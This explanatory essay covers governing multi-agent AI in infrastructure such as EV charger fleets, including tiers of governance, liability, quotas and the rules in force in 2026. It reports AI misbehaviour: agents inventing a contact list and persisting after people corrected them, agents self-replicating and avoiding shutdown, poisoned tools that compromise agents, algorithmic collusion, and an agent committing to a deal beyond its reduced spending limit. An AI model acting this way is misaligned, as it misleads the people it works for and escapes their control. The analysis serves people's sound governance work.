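A single charger can belong to all three tiers at once. It is under singular governance when it exchanges readings with chargers from the same manufacturer, which writes the software for them all. It is under federated governance when it shares a street cable with another company's chargers under the network company's rules. If the householder then installs an AI assistant that changes the charging times, the charger is also in an open environment, because the assistant's developer has no agreement with any of the other parties. Reid and colleagues warn that companies can miss this move into an open environment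 when they design a service for human customers and the customers start sending agents instead.

### When one organisation governs every agent

Agents can mislead one another even when one organisation owns them all. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about a third of multi-agent failures came from poor coordination between agents. Adding agents to check the work helps less than it seems to. Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

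False information can also become part of a group's shared records. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file named after the list, which the agents then treated as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Using models from more than one company did not prevent the mistake.

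Other failures concern authority. An agent that lacks permission to do something may ask an agent with permission to do it, and the second agent may comply without checking who approved the request. If an agent starts several others and then shuts down, the others may keep running with nobody in charge.

The organisation can apply all the controls for these failures itself. It can require fixed message formats, so that a missing entry stops the process instead of leaving the next agent to guess. It can check permission at each important action, and ensure that shutting down an agent also shuts down everything it started. It can test its human reviewers by adding known errors to the queue of requests and counting how many they catch.

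Reid and colleagues name four problems that such an organisation cannot solve alone:

- Methods for testing a whole group of agents are immature, partly because the same starting point can lead to different results.
- Risk assessors have to approve systems whose possible actions nobody can list, so many systems never get beyond the experimental stage.
- Future agents may stop reasoning in language that people can read.
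- Companies seldom publish the failures that they catch internally.

### When several organisations agree on rules

Aviation shows that federated governance can work. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet such flights are routine because both countries follow a shared framework. For agents, Reid and colleagues divide such a framework into an agreement, which binds the organisations, and shared infrastructure, which carries the agents' messages and can enforce some of the rules automatically.

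One new kind of failure occurs when organisations use the same term differently. Suppose a network company sends every charger on a street the limit "32". One manufacturer's software reads the number as 32 amperes, or about 7.4 kilowatts at 230 volts, and another's reads it as 32 kilowatts. An automatic format check would accept the message in both cases, because 32 is a permitted number. The agreement has to define the unit, and a joint test would show whether everyone had applied the definition.

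Other failures occur because the owners want different things. A charger could get more than its share of a cable's capacity by reporting that its car is always needed by 5 a.m. Agents may also exhaust a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues simulated groups of language-model agents drawing on resources such as fisheries and pastures. With neutral instructions, the agents quickly depleted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. One company could not solve this by taking less, since its competitors could take whatever it left.

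Companies may even profit from a failure. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit means of communicating. The finding matters for electricity, even though these algorithms were not language models, because software such as Tesla's Autobidder already bids on behalf of a large battery in South Australia. A company has little reason to look for collusion that benefits it, so whoever runs the market has to monitor for it.

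Deals between companies are also hard to reverse. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that checks its $20,000 spending limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through, but the agent still agrees to a price above the new limit, and the seller expects payment. Similarly, an aggregator's agent could sell 50 megawatts of battery power after the company had cut its limit to 20.

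Control is divided among the companies, the agreement between them and their shared infrastructure. Each company can require a person to approve large commitments by its own agents. The agreement can require joint tests, incident reports and a way of settling disputes. The shared infrastructure can impose quotas, delay transactions so people have time to cancel them, and pause trading when many agents act in unison. However, software suppliers may adopt incompatible standards, and researchers are still developing methods for independent companies to test their agents together.

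### When nobody sets the rules

In an open environment, an agent cannot easily tell an honest mistake from an attack. It may not even know how many parties it is dealing with. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers identified only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person.

Reid and colleagues also describe malicious instructions that spread through shared software tools, agents that copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and groups of agents that gain control of the registries and reputation scores that others rely on. The evidence for these risks is uneven. Researchers have shown that poisoned tools can compromise agents, but nobody has yet observed agents taking over shared infrastructure on a large scale.

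A company's main options are to restrict its agents to narrow tasks and have them treat every message as potentially hostile, or to adopt voluntary standards for identity and conduct, which protect it only when the other party has adopted them too. In either case, it can cap how much its agents spend and how quickly they act. Anything more requires collective action, and most of the necessary institutions do not exist. For example, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's service to try.

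Physical infrastructure has an advantage here, because every charger is connected to a cable that some company owns. A network company can set conditions for connecting a device even if it knows nothing about the app that controls it. Manufacturers can help by designing the charger so that it doesn't have to carry out every command from an app. For example, the charger could cancel its random delay only if someone pressed a button on the unit.

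### What each party can prove

The table applies this to the charger fleet, which has several manufacturers and aggregators. "Network operator" covers both the local network company and the regional grid operator.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What others can ask it to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The software and test results for its own chargers | Design and updates | Each version spreads its delays evenly; updates go out in stages |
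| Aggregator | Its own customers, their settings and their charging plans | Enrolment; goals and limits for its own fleet | How many chargers it has enrolled; how many owners have cancelled the delay |
| Network operator | Load, voltage and frequency, but not which company's devices caused a change | Connection conditions; emergency disconnection | Its published limits suit the cables and the available reserves |
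| Household | When it needs the car; what else it has plugged in | The override; which apps it installs | Very little, beyond a proper installation |
| Regulator | What companies report or must disclose on demand | Approvals and penalties | It has checked the evidence and somebody is responsible for the total |

No party automatically knows how many chargers respond to the same price. Suppose three aggregators each enrol 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts, with random delays of up to 600 seconds. When the price falls, each company's demand rises by

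100,000 × 7 kW × 60 / 600 = 70 MW per minute

Each company can prove that its fleet stays far below the 200-megawatt limit, but the three fleets together reach 210. An assessor who received three separate safety cases could approve all of them, and the grid would still be unsafe.

### Liability when every company complied

If the surge caused a blackout, investigators would have to determine which agents caused it and who authorised those agents to act. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate questions. Good records can show who authorised the agents, but the question of which agents caused the blackout may have no satisfactory answer, because the harm would have come from many actions that were each reasonable.

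Lawyers commonly begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular company's actions. Without any one of the three aggregators, demand would have risen by only 140 megawatts, too little to cause the blackout, so each of them counts as a cause. A fourth aggregator of the same size would bring the total rise to 280 megawatts. Removing any one of the four would then leave a rise of 210 megawatts, still enough to cause the blackout, so by the same test none of them caused it, even though the total rise was larger. Courts have other tests for such cases, but Reid and colleagues consider it largely unresolved how existing law applies to agents.

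New European rules on product liability help with part of this. They treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. However, each company must first be liable in its own right, and the surge may have happened without a defect in any charger.

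It is easier to settle responsibility in advance. The network operator could divide the 200 megawatts into four quotas of 50. An aggregator with 100,000 chargers would then need random delays of at least

700 MW × 60 / 50 MW = 840 seconds

which is well within the 1,800 seconds that British chargers must support. Delays of 900 seconds would leave some margin, with a combined rise of about 187 megawatts. If a surge still happened, investigators could compare each company's demand with its quota. They would not need to decide whose chargers were the decisive ones.

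### Evidence that can cross company boundaries

Quotas work only if companies can check one another's claims without handing over all their software and customer data. Several mechanisms, some more developed than others, could help.

| Mechanism | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Interface contracts | Fixed message formats; conditions for connecting to the grid | Shared definitions and guarantees that work across all suppliers |
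| Agent identity | Mature standards for digital credentials | A widely trusted issuer for agents; a reliable way to cancel credentials |
| Shared incident records | Public databases of AI incidents | Routine sharing of failures that companies catch internally |
| Joint tests | Early environments in which agents compete and cooperate | Permanent test sites open to independent companies |
| Proofs that protect private data | The cryptographic methods | Trusted public services that issue and check such claims |

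Interface contracts are the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier, applied between companies such as a manufacturer and the network company.

Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, made it easy for websites to get the certificates that prove their identity and secure their connections, and these certificates became nearly universal. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Current systems avoid this problem by making credentials expire quickly, which does not suit devices that run for years.

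Each company could cryptographically sign a log of what its own agents did, so that it could not change its account of an incident later. If an aggregator's log shows a command to stop and the manufacturer's log shows the charger received a command to start, investigators know to examine what happened between the two.

Of these mechanisms, only joint tests could reveal an interaction nobody had thought of. Without them, a company has to invent plausible versions of its competitors' agents to test against, so the result depends on how well it guesses.

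Privacy need not prevent companies from proving that they are within a shared limit. Suppose aggregators A, B and C plan rises of 70, 60 and 50 megawatts per minute, and none wants to reveal its plan. They can take these steps:

1. Each pair privately agrees on a random number. A and B choose 400, B and C choose 250, and C and A choose 900.
2. In each pair, the company named first adds the number to its plan and the other subtracts it.
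3. A publishes 70 + 400 − 900 = −430, B publishes 60 − 400 + 250 = −90, and C publishes 50 − 250 + 900 = 700.
4. The network operator adds the three published figures. The random numbers cancel, leaving 180.

The operator learns that the total is below 200 but not what any one company plans. Real systems use much larger random numbers, because small ones could partly reveal a company's figure. More advanced methods let a company prove that its figure is below its quota without revealing the figure. Reid and colleagues give the similar example of an agent proving it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its bank balance.

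None of these methods detects a company that enters a false figure. If A plans 120 megawatts but enters 70, the calculation still gives 180. Somebody has to compare the entered figures with meter readings afterwards.

Companies will share information on such terms if they benefit. In 2025, the payments network Swift ran a trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But the banks all wanted to catch the same criminals, and competing aggregators may have less in common.

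### The rules in late 2026

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argued in *Load-Bearing* (December 2026) that US infrastructure was adopting AI faster than anyone could guard against the risks. The rules that had appeared by then vary a good deal in force and scope.

The nine agencies' guidance on AI in operational technology, published in December 2025, is voluntary. CISA and its partners organise it around four principles for owners and operators:

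1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether there is a good case for using AI in operational technology, and manage the data, the suppliers and the integration with existing equipment.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with continuous testing and attention to regulations.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, and include AI in plans for responding to incidents.

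All four are sensible for the owner of a single plant, and the second reflects the importance of suppliers. None mentions interactions between different owners' agents.

In April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a "profile", or guide, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines the profile, which is meant to help operators tell suppliers what they require, including predictable behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. This could make it easier for companies to share evidence. The outline does not discuss interactions between agents, although one of its examples is software that manages scattered data centres without overloading the local grid. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites comments from companies in every infrastructure sector. NIST does not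 appear to have published a draft by early December.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One of the Act's examples is a system that monitors water pressure. Suppliers of such components must manage the risks, document the design, and provide for record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this category. Whether a supplier must already comply depends on that amendment.

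The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with other systems. But it places this duty on the supplier of each system and makes nobody responsible for the combined result. It also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered Germany's solar inverters, which could have disconnected 9 gigawatts at once.

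New York's order of 17 September 2026 is also binding, but it mainly requires utilities to provide information. Utility Dive reports that they must list their uses of AI and disclose their policies and procedures for it, and that the state's Public Service Commission will judge those procedures against commonly accepted governance frameworks. The 60-day deadline fell in mid-November. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year. The order's definition of AI includes software that only makes recommendations. However, the order applies to electric, gas and water utilities, so a charger fleet run by an independent aggregator might not appear in any inventory.

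| Rule | Binding? | Who has to act | Interactions between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agencies' principles | No | Infrastructure owners and operators | Not mentioned in the four principles |
| NIST's planned profile | No | Nobody yet | Not mentioned in the outline |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from its start date | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Each system must withstand errors from others |
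| New York's order | Yes | Electric, gas and water utilities | No limits set; utilities supply information |
| British charge point rules | Yes | Sellers of charge points | Addressed through the random delay |

The British rules and Europe's requirement that solar inverters reduce their output in stages deal with interactions most directly, though neither is about AI. Each addresses one interaction that somebody had already identified and does not require anyone to look for others.

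### Whether to certify the whole system

One response would be to have a single authority certify the whole fleet. One reason is that the three aggregators had each met their own duty, but no duty covered their combined rise of 210 megawatts. An authority could also require joint tests and incident reports that companies would not volunteer. Reid and colleagues note that communities have preserved shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated breaches, all of which need someone to administer them.

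Opponents can reply that the fleet changes too often to certify as a whole. If 300,000 chargers last ten years each, about 82 are replaced every day. Ten manufacturers with monthly updates would release 120 software versions a year. Security fixes would be delayed if an authority had to approve every change, and automatic approval would add no assurance. Companies might also rely on the authority's certificate and stop looking for problems themselves.

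An authority's mistakes would also apply to everyone. If Germany's technical rules had let each manufacturer choose its own threshold, the solar inverters would probably not all have had the same dangerous one.

These are good arguments against certifying each new combination of devices, but they do not show that separate duties are enough. Someone still has to derive the duties from a limit on the whole system and check that together they keep the system within it. An authority could certify the conditions for joining the fleet, such as a quota, a minimum random delay and staged updates at agreed times. Companies could then replace chargers and release software without new approval if they met those conditions. The manufacturers' two trials would no longer fall on the same night, because the authority would have given them different dates.

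Quotas work for hazards that are the sum of each company's contribution. They would not have prevented the second wave of disconnections in Virginia in 2026, which was a reaction to the first. To find that kind of hazard, an authority needs accurate models of how each company's equipment responds to a disturbance, and the power to demand them. The regional grid operator is the natural body to run tests with these models, since it already balances supply and demand. A regulator would have to check its work, because the limits the operator sets could be wrong.

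The authority would also need the power to close enrolment when the fleet reaches its maximum size, since aggregators are unlikely to turn away paying customers just because their competitors have enrolled too many.
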